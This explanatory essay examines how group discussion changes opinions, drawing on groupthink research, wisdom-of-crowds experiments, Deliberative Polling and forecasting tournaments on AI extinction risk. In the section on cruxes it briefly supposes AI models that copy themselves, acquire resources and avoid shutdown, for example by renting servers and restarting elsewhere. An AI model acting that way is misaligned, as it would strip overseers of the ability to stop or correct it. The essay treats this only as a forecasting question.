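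Michael and colleagues suggest that people who criticise the field's scientific standards may be less likely to do so in public. They offer a different explanation for why researchers might underestimate support for ideas from linguistics and cognitive science. Many researchers may want to use these ideas but not know how to get results from them, so they publish little work that does. Their colleagues would then see few such papers and conclude that few people value the ideas. If so, people can misjudge a field's views even when nobody is hiding an opinion.

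Some of the gap may also be due to who took part. Only about 5% of eligible researchers did, and 73% of respondents worked in academia. Among those in industry, 68% wanted more use of neighbouring sciences, compared with 85% of academics. But even 68% is well above the average prediction of 53%, so the shortage of industry researchers doesn't explain the whole gap.

In 2024 the technology company AE Studio surveyed about 125 people who worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, report that respondents first rated statements according to their own views and later estimated what "the alignment research community as a whole" believed. Most did not expect AGI within five years but thought the community did. They also thought the community saw alignment work as incompatible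 with making AI more capable, a view most respondents rejected.

Berg and colleagues describe these errors as a false-consensus effect, but the result on AGI fits pluralistic ignorance better. A false-consensus effect would have led people who didn't expect AGI soon to overestimate how many others agreed with them, but they underestimated it.

The same people predicted very accurately which research directions their colleagues found promising. They knew that tests of what models can do and studies of how models work internally were the most popular, and that theoretical approaches were the least popular. This is plausibly because researchers show which directions they favour by the projects they choose. Few of them have to act publicly on their beliefs about when AGI will arrive, so their colleagues may infer the community's views from the people who talk about it most.

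The survey doesn't prove that respondents were wrong about the community. Berg and colleagues recruited nearly all of them through a post on one online forum, LessWrong, and most were under 30. If people who expected AGI soon were less likely to fill in the form, respondents may have judged the whole community correctly. The question was also vague, because someone asked about the community "as a whole" may think of its best-known members.

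### Groupthink and its critics

People often use "groupthink" for all of these problems, but Irving Janis, the psychologist who made the term famous in 1972, meant something more specific. He had studied disastrous decisions in American foreign policy, such as the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. In his model, a close-knit group is at risk if it is cut off from outside advice, under stress, and led by someone who makes their preference clear. Its members then care more about staying united than about judging their options realistically. They censor their doubts, take silence for agreement, and pressure anyone who objects, so the group considers few alternatives and overlooks serious risks.

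Janis's theory of groupthink is much more famous than it is well supported. He drew it mainly from decisions he already knew had gone badly, and someone who knows a decision failed can find signs of self-censorship in almost any meeting. He included some successes for comparison, but a handful of cases can't show which of the conditions he proposed matter.

Experiments have supported parts of Janis's groupthink model at best. In 1977, Matie Flowers varied how close-knit small teams were and how their leaders behaved. Teams whose leaders encouraged discussion suggested more solutions and used more of the available facts. How close-knit the teams were made no difference, although this was central to Janis's theory. Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller reviewed the research in 1993 and found no convincing support for the model as a whole. Robert Baron argued in 2005 that the symptoms are real but common,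 and appear in groups without the conditions Janis thought necessary.

The narrower mechanisms explain more because each identifies a particular loss that researchers can test for separately. Even the Bay of Pigs involved more than one. Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, opposed the invasion in private memos but later reproached himself for saying so little in the meetings, which looks like conformity. But the planners also assumed that the invaders could escape to the mountains if the landing failed. Schlesinger later admitted that he and his colleagues hadn't fully realised that the mountains were eighty miles away, across swamp and jungle. More courage in the meetings could have corrected that mistake only if somebody who knew the geography had mentioned it.

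Janis's theory could also give an organiser false confidence. It implies that a workshop should be fairly safe if the participants have only just met and have no dominant leader or crisis to deal with. The students in Franzen and Mader's experiment met those conditions, but they still gave the group's wrong answer a third of the time.

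## How discussion changes the range of opinions in experiments

Group members' opinions become more alike both when people give in to the group and when they learn from one another. Researchers have compared people's opinions before and after discussion many times, and their results seem to conflict. In some experiments the groups moved towards an extreme, in others they became more accurate, and in others they hardly changed as groups. Part of the confusion is that people use the word "polarisation" for several different changes.

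### Four changes and how to measure them

Suppose five people estimate the probability that a treaty on AI will be in force by 2040. The first row of the table gives their estimates before discussion, and each other row gives one possible result of the discussion.

| | Five estimates (%) | Mean | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before discussion | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 60 | 14 |
| Narrowing | 50, 55, 60, 65, 70 | 60 | 7 |
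| Shift of the average | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 50 | 14 |
| Group polarisation | 55, 65, 75, 85, 95 | 75 | 14 |
| Division into two camps | 40, 40, 40, 90, 90 | 60 | 24 |

*Narrowing* is a fall in the spread of opinions. A *shift* is any change in the average opinion. *Group polarisation* is a shift in the direction the group already leaned. These five thought a treaty more likely than not, and discussion made them more confident of it. *Division* means that opinions gather into two clusters with few people in between. Journalists usually mean division when they call a country polarised, but a group that polarises in the psychologists' sense can end up unanimous.

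Opinions can also narrow and polarise at the same time, as they would if the five finished at 80, 80, 85, 85 and 90.

Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, put opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 and measure two of these changes as follows:

narrowing = standard deviation before − standard deviation after

polarisation = mean after − mean before (with the sign reversed if the group started below 0.5)

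In the table, the narrowed group scores about 0.07 for narrowing, and the polarised group scores 0.15 for polarisation. The group whose average fell from 60% to 50% scores −0.10 for polarisation, which Luskin and colleagues call moderation.

The polarisation formula works for questions with a neutral midpoint, such as whether people support a policy, but it can mislead when people are estimating probabilities. If a group's average estimate of the risk of human extinction rises from 20% to 30%, this counts as moderation under the formula, although the group has become more alarmed. For such questions, it makes more sense to check whether the group has moved further from the average of a wider population.

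The opinions people state in public can also change differently from their private ones. Five participants might all say "about 60%" at the end of a session, then write their original estimates on an anonymous form. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes a 1955 experiment in which Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard repeated Asch's test of conformity. Some subjects could see one another, while others answered anonymously. Both groups conformed, but the anonymous subjects did so significantly less.

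Deutsch and Gerard called it *normative influence* when people go along with a group to avoid disapproval, and *informational influence* when they treat the group's answers as evidence.

### Like-minded groups in Colorado

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports an experiment in which 63 citizens of Colorado met in groups. Some groups came from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and the others from Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. Every group discussed climate change, affirmative action, and civil unions for same-sex couples.

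The liberals became more liberal on all three, and the conservatives became more conservative. Opinions within each group became more uniform, while the gap between the two cities grew. Anyone who attended only one of the meetings would have seen people reaching agreement and missed the division between the cities.

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010) report in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* that even people's anonymous statements became more extreme and more alike after discussion with like-minded people. So at least some participants seem to have changed their minds rather than just gone along with the group.

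One common explanation is that members of a like-minded group hear a one-sided selection of arguments. Suppose six people each know three arguments for a carbon tax that the others don't know, and all six know the same single argument against it. After they share everything, each knows eighteen arguments for the tax and one against, and so has a reason to support it more strongly than before. But they would be wrong to treat the arguments they heard as a fair sample of all the arguments.

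The experiment can't show that like-mindedness was the cause. Each group's members came from one city, so nobody knows what the same people would have done in a group with mixed views.

### Estimates that researchers can check

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) used questions with known answers, so the researchers could measure whether a group moved closer to the truth, which they could not do with a question such as civil unions. They tested 144 students in Zurich in twelve sessions of twelve. The students sat in separate cubicles and estimated six quantities, such as the number of murders registered in Switzerland in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for every estimate within 40% of the truth, with more for closer estimates.

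For two of the questions, the students saw nothing of the others' answers between rounds. For another two they saw the average of all twelve, and for the remaining two they saw every estimate. They never spoke to one another. When they could see other people's answers, three things happened:

- The estimates narrowed sharply, but the group's collective estimate did not become significantly more accurate.
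- The true answer moved towards the edge of the group's range. Lorenz and colleagues scored each group from 6, if half of its estimates fell on either side of the truth, to 0, if the truth lay outside all of them. Seeing others' answers lowered the score by about one point.
- The students became more confident than those who revised their answers alone.

An official who consulted such a group would find its members confident and in close agreement, but the range of their answers would be less likely to include the truth.

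The collective estimate didn't get worse, although the paper's title suggests that influence made the crowd less accurate, and the individual students' estimates improved. The diversity prediction theorem implies that the average individual error must fall if the variance falls while the error of the average stays about the same. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* reports a similar gain for individuals. People in groups of six guessed a proportion three times and saw one another's guesses in between. Their median error, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then to 9.8.

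The collective estimate in Zurich may also have improved slightly because of the kind of average some students saw. The true number of murders was 198, but the students' first guesses had a mean of 838 because a few were enormous. Lorenz and colleagues therefore judged the groups by the geometric mean, which was 174. It averages the logarithms of the guesses, so that half the truth and double the truth cancel out. The students who saw an average saw the ordinary mean, which was usually far too high. Since most guesses were too low, seeing it tended to pull them up towards the truth. Lorenz and colleagues give this explanation for the small decline they found in the collective error.

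### Equal and unequal influence

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, tested whether the effect depends on who can influence whom. Lerner (2017), in *Penn Study*, describes the design. More than 1,300 people took part online and made three guesses at quantities such as the number of calories in a plate of food. They could earn up to $10 for an accurate final guess. Becker and colleagues randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

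- In decentralised networks of 40, everyone had the same number of contacts and saw their guesses between rounds.
- In centralised networks of 40, one person was connected to everybody else.
- In a control condition, people revised their guesses without seeing anyone else's.

In the decentralised networks, guesses became more alike and their average became more accurate. The control groups did not improve. According to Becker's thesis, the result in the centralised networks depended on the person at the centre, and the average was as likely to get worse as to get better.

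Guesses can move closer together and improve at the same time. Suppose a meal contains 600 calories and five people guess 300, 350, 400, 550 and 650, for an average of 450. If they all see that average and move halfway towards it, the range of guesses narrows but the average stays at 450, because the upward and downward moves cancel out.

If the two people with the best guesses, 550 and 650, are more confident and move only a tenth of the way towards the average, the guesses become 375, 400, 425, 540 and 630. The average rises to 474, which is closer to the truth. Becker and colleagues explain their result in the same way, saying that people whose first guesses were better tended to revise them less and so pulled the others towards them.

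The same five people could instead form a centralised network. If the person who guessed 300 keeps that guess and the other four move halfway towards it, the average falls from 450 to 375. If the other four instead move halfway towards the person who guessed 650, the average rises to 550, a better result than the equal network gave.

Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation, the concentration of influence in a few members, the key network property that governs whether a crowd is wise. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four sets of experimental data covering 2,885 people and concluded that the effect of centralisation also depends on how the initial estimates are distributed. When a crowd starts with a strong bias, a dominant member with a better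 estimate can correct it. Equal influence is still the safer choice for a workshop, because an organiser usually doesn't know in advance whether the dominant person's estimate is better than the group's.

### Averaging the answers of small groups

In these experiments people exchanged only numbers, but in a 2018 study Joaquin Navajas and colleagues let people talk. They put general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, to a live audience of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires. People first answered alone. Then many of them formed groups of five, discussed some of the questions and agreed on one answer for each. The average of the groups' answers was more accurate than the average of the original individual answers. Even the average of four groups' answers, which came from twenty people, was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers.

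Opinions inside each group narrowed to a single answer, but the groups did not influence one another. If a persuasive person misled one group of five, the mistake stayed in that group, and other groups' mistakes could offset it. A workshop of thirty could copy this by splitting into six groups and averaging their answers. In a plenary discussion, the same person could mislead all thirty.

Becker notes that Navajas and colleagues surveyed participants and found that giving explicit arguments was an important part of the discussions. This would help explain why people gained so much from talking. But Navajas and colleagues did not test groups that exchanged only written numbers, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the arguments.

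### Deliberative Polling

Most questions about policy have no answer that researchers can look up. For these, the political scientist James Fishkin developed Deliberative Polling, a method of finding out what the public would think if people had time and information. Organisers follow these steps:

1. They draw a random sample of the population and pay people to come, so that those with little interest in the subject come too.
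2. They send everyone briefing materials that are accurate and give each side's case.
3. They assign people at random to small groups, each with a moderator who intervenes lightly.
4. They alternate these discussions with sessions in which participants question a panel of experts.
5. They collect opinions through anonymous questionnaires before and after the event.

Participants don't have to agree on anything. Moderators discourage votes, shows of hands and statements such as "I prefer policy X", but participants can say what effects they expect a policy to have and whether those would be good.

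Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues analysed 21 of these polls, with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. They counted each group once for every issue it discussed, which gave 2,601 cases. Opinions narrowed in 59.5% of these, but the standard deviation fell by only 0.013 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two people in a group of twenty could produce a larger fall by each moving a tenth of the scale towards the middle. Groups polarised in 45.4% of cases, slightly less often than expected by chance, and on average they moved 0.022 towards the midpoint.

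Participants did change their minds. On average they moved by 0.203, which is about four-fifths of a step on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The more advantaged members did not consistently win the others over. Luskin and colleagues found that groups moved towards the initial views of their men, their better-educated members and their richer members in slightly under half of cases.

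Some individual polls produced much larger changes. In one reported by Colorado Politics (2026), support among Republicans for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%. Many had worried about crime and unpaid taxes, and the discussions covered evidence on both. The report calls this "striking depolarization", which fairly describes the change in the party's average. But these Republicans also went from mostly agreeing with one another to being split 40 to 60 between supporters and everyone else. Discussion can therefore reduce disagreement between two parties while increasing it within one of them.

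Fishkin and his colleagues have an obvious interest in showing that their method works, but Sunstein, one of the best-known critics of group discussion, accepts their main result. In *The Law of Group Polarization*, Sunstein (1999) called group polarisation a "striking empirical regularity". A year later, Sunstein (2000) granted that Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarise, and attributed this to the setting and the briefing materials.

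The polls combine a random sample, briefings, moderators, experts and private answers, and Luskin and colleagues admit that there isn't much systematic evidence on what each feature contributes. Hardly any AI workshops have all these features. Their organisers choose whom to invite and often want a joint statement at the end.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Who was in the groups | What they exchanged | Spread | Average |
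| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schkade and colleagues | Like-minded citizens | Arguments and opinions | Narrowed | Moved further the way it leaned |
| Lorenz and colleagues | Students | Numbers only | Narrowed | No significant gain in accuracy |
| Becker and colleagues, decentralised networks | Online participants | Numbers only | Narrowed | More accurate |
| Navajas and colleagues | A live audience in groups of five | Arguments and numbers | Narrowed to one answer per group | More accurate |
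| Luskin and colleagues | Random samples of the public | Arguments, with briefings and experts | Narrowed very slightly | Moved very slightly towards the middle |

The most plausible reason why the Colorado groups polarised and the Deliberative Polls didn't is who took part. A random sample brings arguments from several sides, while a like-minded group may not hear the other side's. In an experiment that Kim Strandberg and colleagues published in 2019, however, like-minded groups polarised when they talked freely, but not when they had a facilitator and rules for the discussion. Organisers who can't change who attends may therefore still be able to reduce the risk of polarisation by using both.

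Becker and colleagues assigned people at random to the two kinds of network, so equal influence clearly mattered in their experiment. It can't explain why they found an improvement and Lorenz and colleagues didn't, because the students in Zurich had equal influence too. The two results may not conflict much. Lorenz and colleagues had only 24 group results per condition, so they could easily have missed a modest gain, and the collective error did fall slightly.

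When a question has a factual answer, accurate people have a reason to stand firm and researchers can tell whether the group improved, but the group won't necessarily improve. In *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, nearly 2,000 people gave more than 500,000 answers. Crowds did much better on some questions than on others, and seeing other people's answers sometimes led people to herd, which made the crowd less accurate.

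Keeping final opinions private seems to matter least of the four. Opinions in the like-minded groups became more extreme even when they were anonymous, and the students in Zurich converged even though they sat in separate cubicles, where nobody could disapprove of them. Privacy stops people from pretending to agree, but a one-sided discussion or a misleading average can still persuade them.

### Telling learning from copying

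Strong narrowing can result from learning, so it is not always the sign of poor deliberation that Luskin and colleagues suggest. Suppose one of the five people who estimated the chance of a treaty has just come from the negotiations and reports that they have collapsed. All five might then say 10%, and they would be right to agree. But they might also all say 10% because a famous researcher in the room did so without giving a reason. The estimates before and after would be the same in both cases, so the amount of narrowing doesn't show whether people learned something or copied someone.

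If the question has a known answer, a researcher can check whether the average became more accurate after discussion. The study also needs a control group whose members revise their answers alone, because people sometimes improve just by thinking again. Becker criticises a 1973 experiment on group discussion by David Gustafson and colleagues for lacking this control. The groups worked on each task more than once, while the people working alone gave only one estimate, so the groups' advantage may have come from the extra attempts.

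The researcher can also look at who changed their guesses. If people with worse first guesses changed them more than people with better ones, the group was probably using real information. If everyone moved towards the guess of the first or most senior speaker, however accurate that person was, they were probably copying.

When a question has no known answer, researchers can vary what people exchange. They could show some groups only one another's conclusions and show other groups the reasons as well. They could also give some people false figures for what the rest of their group thinks. If opinions move as far in response to conclusions alone, real or invented, as they do in response to reasons, people are copying. A factual quiz before and after the discussion would show whether those who changed their minds had learned anything relevant, although they could still have learned only one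 side's facts, as in a like-minded group.

A workshop can't run most of these tests, but its organisers can collect private estimates before and after the discussion, then ask participants whose estimates changed why they changed them. Someone who learned about the collapsed negotiations can cite them, whereas someone who copied the famous researcher may have no other reason to give.

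## What discussion has done to views on AI risk and policy

In most of those experiments, people's answers moved closer together when they exchanged views. People debating AI risk have converged much less. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people debate threats to humanity for four months. At the end, AI experts still gave a probability of AI wiping out humanity that was about eight times as high as the one skilled forecasters gave.

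### Four months of argument

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The experts specialized in AI, nuclear war, biological threats, climate change or long-run risks in general. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about short-term events.

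*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the tournament worked. Participants first made their forecasts alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate online teams, where they had 59 questions to debate and could revise their forecasts after discussion. Later, participants saw other teams' forecasts and discussions and could revise again.

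In their recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers told applicants that they would write explanations meant to change other people's views in the right direction. They offered prizes for good explanations and for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030, to be paid after those dates.

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for the long-run questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what other forecasters will say. This gives participants a reason to find out what the other side thinks, but not to agree with it. An expert who put the risk of extinction at 20% could score well by predicting that superforecasters would say 0.4%, while still giving 20% as her own forecast.

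The table gives the groups' typical forecasts for 2100. The experts in the first row are the AI experts only.

| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Humanity goes extinct from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| At least a tenth of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 20% | 9% |

The figures in the first two rows are easy to mix up. Karger, the institute's research director, at one point gives 6% and 1% as the forecasts for AI in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), but those are the forecasts for extinction from any cause.

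*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that discussion between experts and superforecasters did not materially change either group's views on extinction. The two groups influenced each other more on some other subjects. On a question about computing for AI in 2030, for example, the experts started far above the superforecasters and came down after discussion, while the superforecasters went up a little.

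Participants made their last forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, so the figures are a poor guide to what either group thinks now, but they are better evidence of how little four months of argument can change people's views.

### What a steady gap can hide

The result is about the gap between the two camps, which can stay the same while opinions within each camp change a lot. The next table shows invented estimates of extinction risk from five superforecasters and five experts.

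| | Before discussion (%) | After discussion (%) | Median before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 0.01, 0.1, 0.4, 2, 20 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.4% |
| Experts | 0.1, 1, 3, 10, 50 | 2, 2.5, 3, 4, 5 | 3% |

Before the discussion, one superforecaster is more worried than four of the five experts, and one expert is less worried than most of the superforecasters. Discussion removes these outliers, leaving every expert more worried than every superforecaster. Neither group's median changes, so a report that gave only the medians would not show this effect.

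This is worth checking because the tournament's participants first held discussions within their own group, as the liberals and conservatives in Colorado did. Opinions within the Colorado groups became more uniform. The experts also had more in common than their jobs suggest, since 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

The standard deviation would be misleading here because a single extreme answer can determine most of it. On the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2030, the superforecasters' median was 0.0001%, but one of them started at 21.9%. If the other 88 had all answered roughly zero, the standard deviation would have been about 2.3 percentage points. It would then have dropped to almost nothing if that one person had left or lowered their answer to near zero, even if nobody else had changed theirs. Comparing the middle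 half of the answers at each stage would be more informative, as would comparing the logarithms of the answers, which Lorenz and colleagues did for guesses about murders.

Dropouts can distort any of these measures. About 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts left before the end. If the people with the most unusual views were the most likely to leave, each camp would look more uniform at the end even if no one had been persuaded. A fair comparison would use only the people who stayed throughout, but it would not show what the others thought by the end.

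### Looking for a question that would settle it

The Forecasting Research Institute followed up with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports on 22 people whom the institute chose because they disagreed about AI. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The eleven people in the "concerned" group were all experts, whom the institute found through the effective altruism community and through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

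Participants spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, forecasting and arguing, online and in video calls. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the human population stays below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. The definition leaves out a future in which people live comfortably but have permanently lost control to machines, which the AI Impacts survey would have counted. A reader of the results objected to the focus on extinction, which he thought perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general.

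The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median sceptic began with a probability of 0.10% and the median concerned participant with 25%. Eight weeks later, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The gap had shrunk by about a fifth, which is more than "no convergence" suggests, but arguments seem to explain only part of the change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The median in a group of eleven is also the sixth-highest answer, so one or two people can shift it.

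The participants' main task was to look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. These questions would usually be answered by 2030. For each candidate, participants forecast the answer and said what they would think about catastrophe if it were yes and if it were no.

The best crux for bringing the two sides together was whether independent evaluators would conclude by 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. The institute named it after ARC Evals, an AI testing group now called METR. The sceptics put the chance of a yes at about 1%, but Karger says a yes would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%.

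An invented example with two participants shows why such a question closes so little of the gap. Nadia, who is worried, puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the evaluators will say yes, which would raise her estimate to 33%. If they say no, she would lower it to 23%. Paul, a sceptic, answers as Karger describes.

If the evaluators say yes, Nadia and Paul end up 32 points apart, further than the 24.9 points that separate them now, because Nadia's estimate rises by more than Paul's. If the evaluators say no, the gap falls to about 22.9 points. Nadia and Paul disagree about how likely a yes is, so let us take the average of their answers, 10.5%. The gap they should then expect is

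0.105 × 32 + 0.895 × 22.9 ≈ 23.9

This is one point less than the current gap. All of the expected narrowing comes from the case where the evaluators find nothing and Nadia is slightly reassured.

The real figure was similar, as the institute expected the ARC Evals question to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. Other questions mattered more to one side than to the other. Karger mentions, for example, that a year-long declared war between major powers would strongly affect the concerned group's estimates, perhaps because it would speed up investment in AI.

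Even a good crux can fail if people disagree about what counts as a yes. One reader asked whether a model would count as able to "avoid being shut down" if it rented servers from several companies and restarted itself on another when one copy went down, or whether it would have to break into secure computing centres, which is much harder. If the two camps read the question differently, they could still be having the same argument in 2030.

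Adversarial collaborations on other subjects have also left most people roughly where they were. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in one reported that they or their opponents had changed their minds to some degree, 24% reported no change, and 41% said that it was complicated. Some had at least learned from a joint study when each side's theory held, but people who disagree about AI in 2100 can't run such a study yet.

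### Why they didn't agree

Perhaps people didn't try hard enough. Several participants in the 2022 tournament complained afterwards about low effort, and one said that only about a third of his team joined the discussion. Another pointed out that the two camps didn't meet until months into the tournament, when the organisers no longer required anyone to post. A superforecaster thought that having 59 questions left too little argument on each. These recollections come from people who chose to comment, but they are consistent with the weak incentives one would expect in a project that lasts for months and pays for its main forecasts by indirect scoring.

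The adversarial collaboration avoided some of these problems. It concentrated on one disagreement and included video calls, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he saw no evidence that people would have agreed after 1,000 hours. That is untested, but if too little effort were the main obstacle, the sceptics should have moved further than they did.

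The sceptics in the collaboration spent two working weeks on the arguments about AI risk, and their median estimate rose by 0.02 percentage points. This also counts against Field's suggestion that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research.

Different expectations about the next few years explain little of the disagreement either, at least on the cruxes that participants found. This is less surprising given the size of the gap, since a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't to move from 0.12% to 20%. Few events before 2030 could be that informative, short of a disaster.

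The two sides agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics saw a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group saw an 88% chance. For severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median forecast was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Karger takes this to mean that they disagree largely about when AI will become dangerous.

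That may be right, but the institute both extended the deadline by centuries and added milder outcomes, such as the loss of half the population or a large fall in well-being. A sceptic could answer 0.12% to one question and 30% to the other because she expects the danger to come later, or because she expects AI to make life much worse without ending it. Asking about the milder outcomes by 2100 would help show which reason applies.

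The institute also found that the two groups disagreed about more than AI. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, so they thought rapid human extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics distrusted as a way to forecast.

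These worldviews probably matter, but naming them doesn't explain much. Saying that sceptics remain unpersuaded by long arguments because they distrust them mostly restates what happened. It would be more useful to know why they distrust such arguments. If they have seen many fail in forecasting tournaments, they have a reason the other side could examine.

Karger and colleagues favour a less flattering explanation, which is that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely when they could not soon be proved wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated other people's long-run forecasts.

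Neither finding is decisive. Someone who sincerely believes that AI will become dangerous in the 2040s will also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. Overestimating other people's worry is a false-consensus effect, which can be rational. Neither finding explains why the superforecasters did not change their views.

Distrust between the camps could have had the same result. Some superforecasters suspected that the excitement about AI in 2022 was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. People who later defended the superforecasters' low estimates argued that engineers who build AI have no special knowledge about whether humanity would lose a war against it. Defenders of the experts replied that the superforecasters' record came mostly from geopolitics, where past events are a better guide than they are for AI.

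One result from the collaboration suggests that people pay close attention to who holds a view. For both camps, a highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. The institute thinks this is most likely because participants would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new information, though they might also just follow their friends. If so, a sceptic may learn more from a fellow sceptic who becomes worried than from a group of worried strangers.

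Lack of effort and short-term expectations look like the weakest of these explanations. Worldview, biased reasoning and distrust are harder to separate because they occurred together in both projects. The sceptics were mostly superforecasters, and the concerned participants were experts who mostly knew people in one community. A researcher could test distrust by showing sceptics the same argument, but telling some that a superforecaster wrote it and others that an AI safety researcher did.

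### What the public has done when asked

Most of the public have spent much less time on AI than these participants, so they may change their minds more easily. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, which James Fishkin directs, has run several deliberations about AI using his method, with briefing materials, small groups and expert panels.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* reports on a forum about chatbots that the lab ran with Meta. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, also from the lab, describes an October 2025 event on the proposals in a Colorado law about AI systems that make decisions about people, for example in hiring or housing. The lab's *People Shaping AI* covers a November 2025 forum on AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf.

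| Forum | Participants | Control group | Changes that the lab's account reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta's forum on chatbots | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | One in each country | Views of AI became more positive, and users and non-users moved closer |
| Colorado law | 202 people across the United States and 52 in Colorado | 273 and 67 people | None |
| AI agents | 503 people in the United States and India | None mentioned | Participants were open to riskier uses if these came with safeguards |

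A control group matters because opinions about AI can change for reasons unrelated to the event. If a chatbot scandal is in the news that week, people who never attended will become more negative too. Researchers can estimate the deliberation's effect by subtracting the control group's change from the participants' change. According to the account of the Meta forum, every country had a control group, but the account doesn't include the two sets of figures.

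None of the three accounts includes the size of any shift or the spread of opinion, so they can't show whether opinions narrowed or whether people with unusual views kept them.

The finding about users and non-users might look like evidence of narrowing, but it concerns only the averages of the two groups. For two groups of equal size,

overall variance = average variance within the groups + variance of the groups' averages

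Suppose users of AI rate it 0.7 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and non-users rate it 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.25 within each group. The standard deviation for everyone together is about 0.27. If deliberation closed the gap between the groups but left the differences within them unchanged, the overall standard deviation would fall only to 0.25. Nearly all the disagreement would remain, because most of it is within the groups.

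In the forum on AI agents, participants favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medicine and finance. In deliberation, they were open to these uses with safeguards, such as having the user approve an action before the agent completes it. They may have changed their minds, or they may have been answering a more detailed question. Someone can consistently oppose letting an AI agent manage their money but accept it with an approval step.

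Six companies that develop or use AI, including Meta and Microsoft, took part in that forum. The Collective Intelligence Project, whose workshop prompt asked for outlier opinions, and other outside organisations vetted the briefing materials for balance. Vetting is a sensible protection when companies have a stake in the answers, but it can't ensure that participants raise objections the materials leave out.

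### An hour at Harvard and a day at a workshop

The lab's Alice Siu noted that the shift in the Meta forum was especially large among people who had known little about AI. The same pattern appears in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the closest thing to a before-and-after study of a single meeting about AI risk.

At Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why he expects advanced AI to cause human extinction. He then spent 35 minutes discussing this with Greg Kestin, who teaches in Harvard's physics department and raised counterarguments, and 13 minutes answering audience questions. Kestin and Soares compared the anonymous answers of 89 people before and after the event.

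Participants' average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies develop AI largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54) gave the same answer as before, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. The changes depended heavily on how much people already knew.

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
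| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Before the event, people's estimates were not significantly related to how much they knew. Afterwards, those who knew less gave higher estimates. The event seems to have raised the average and created a difference between newcomers and experts, although only two experts changed their estimates and that could easily be chance.

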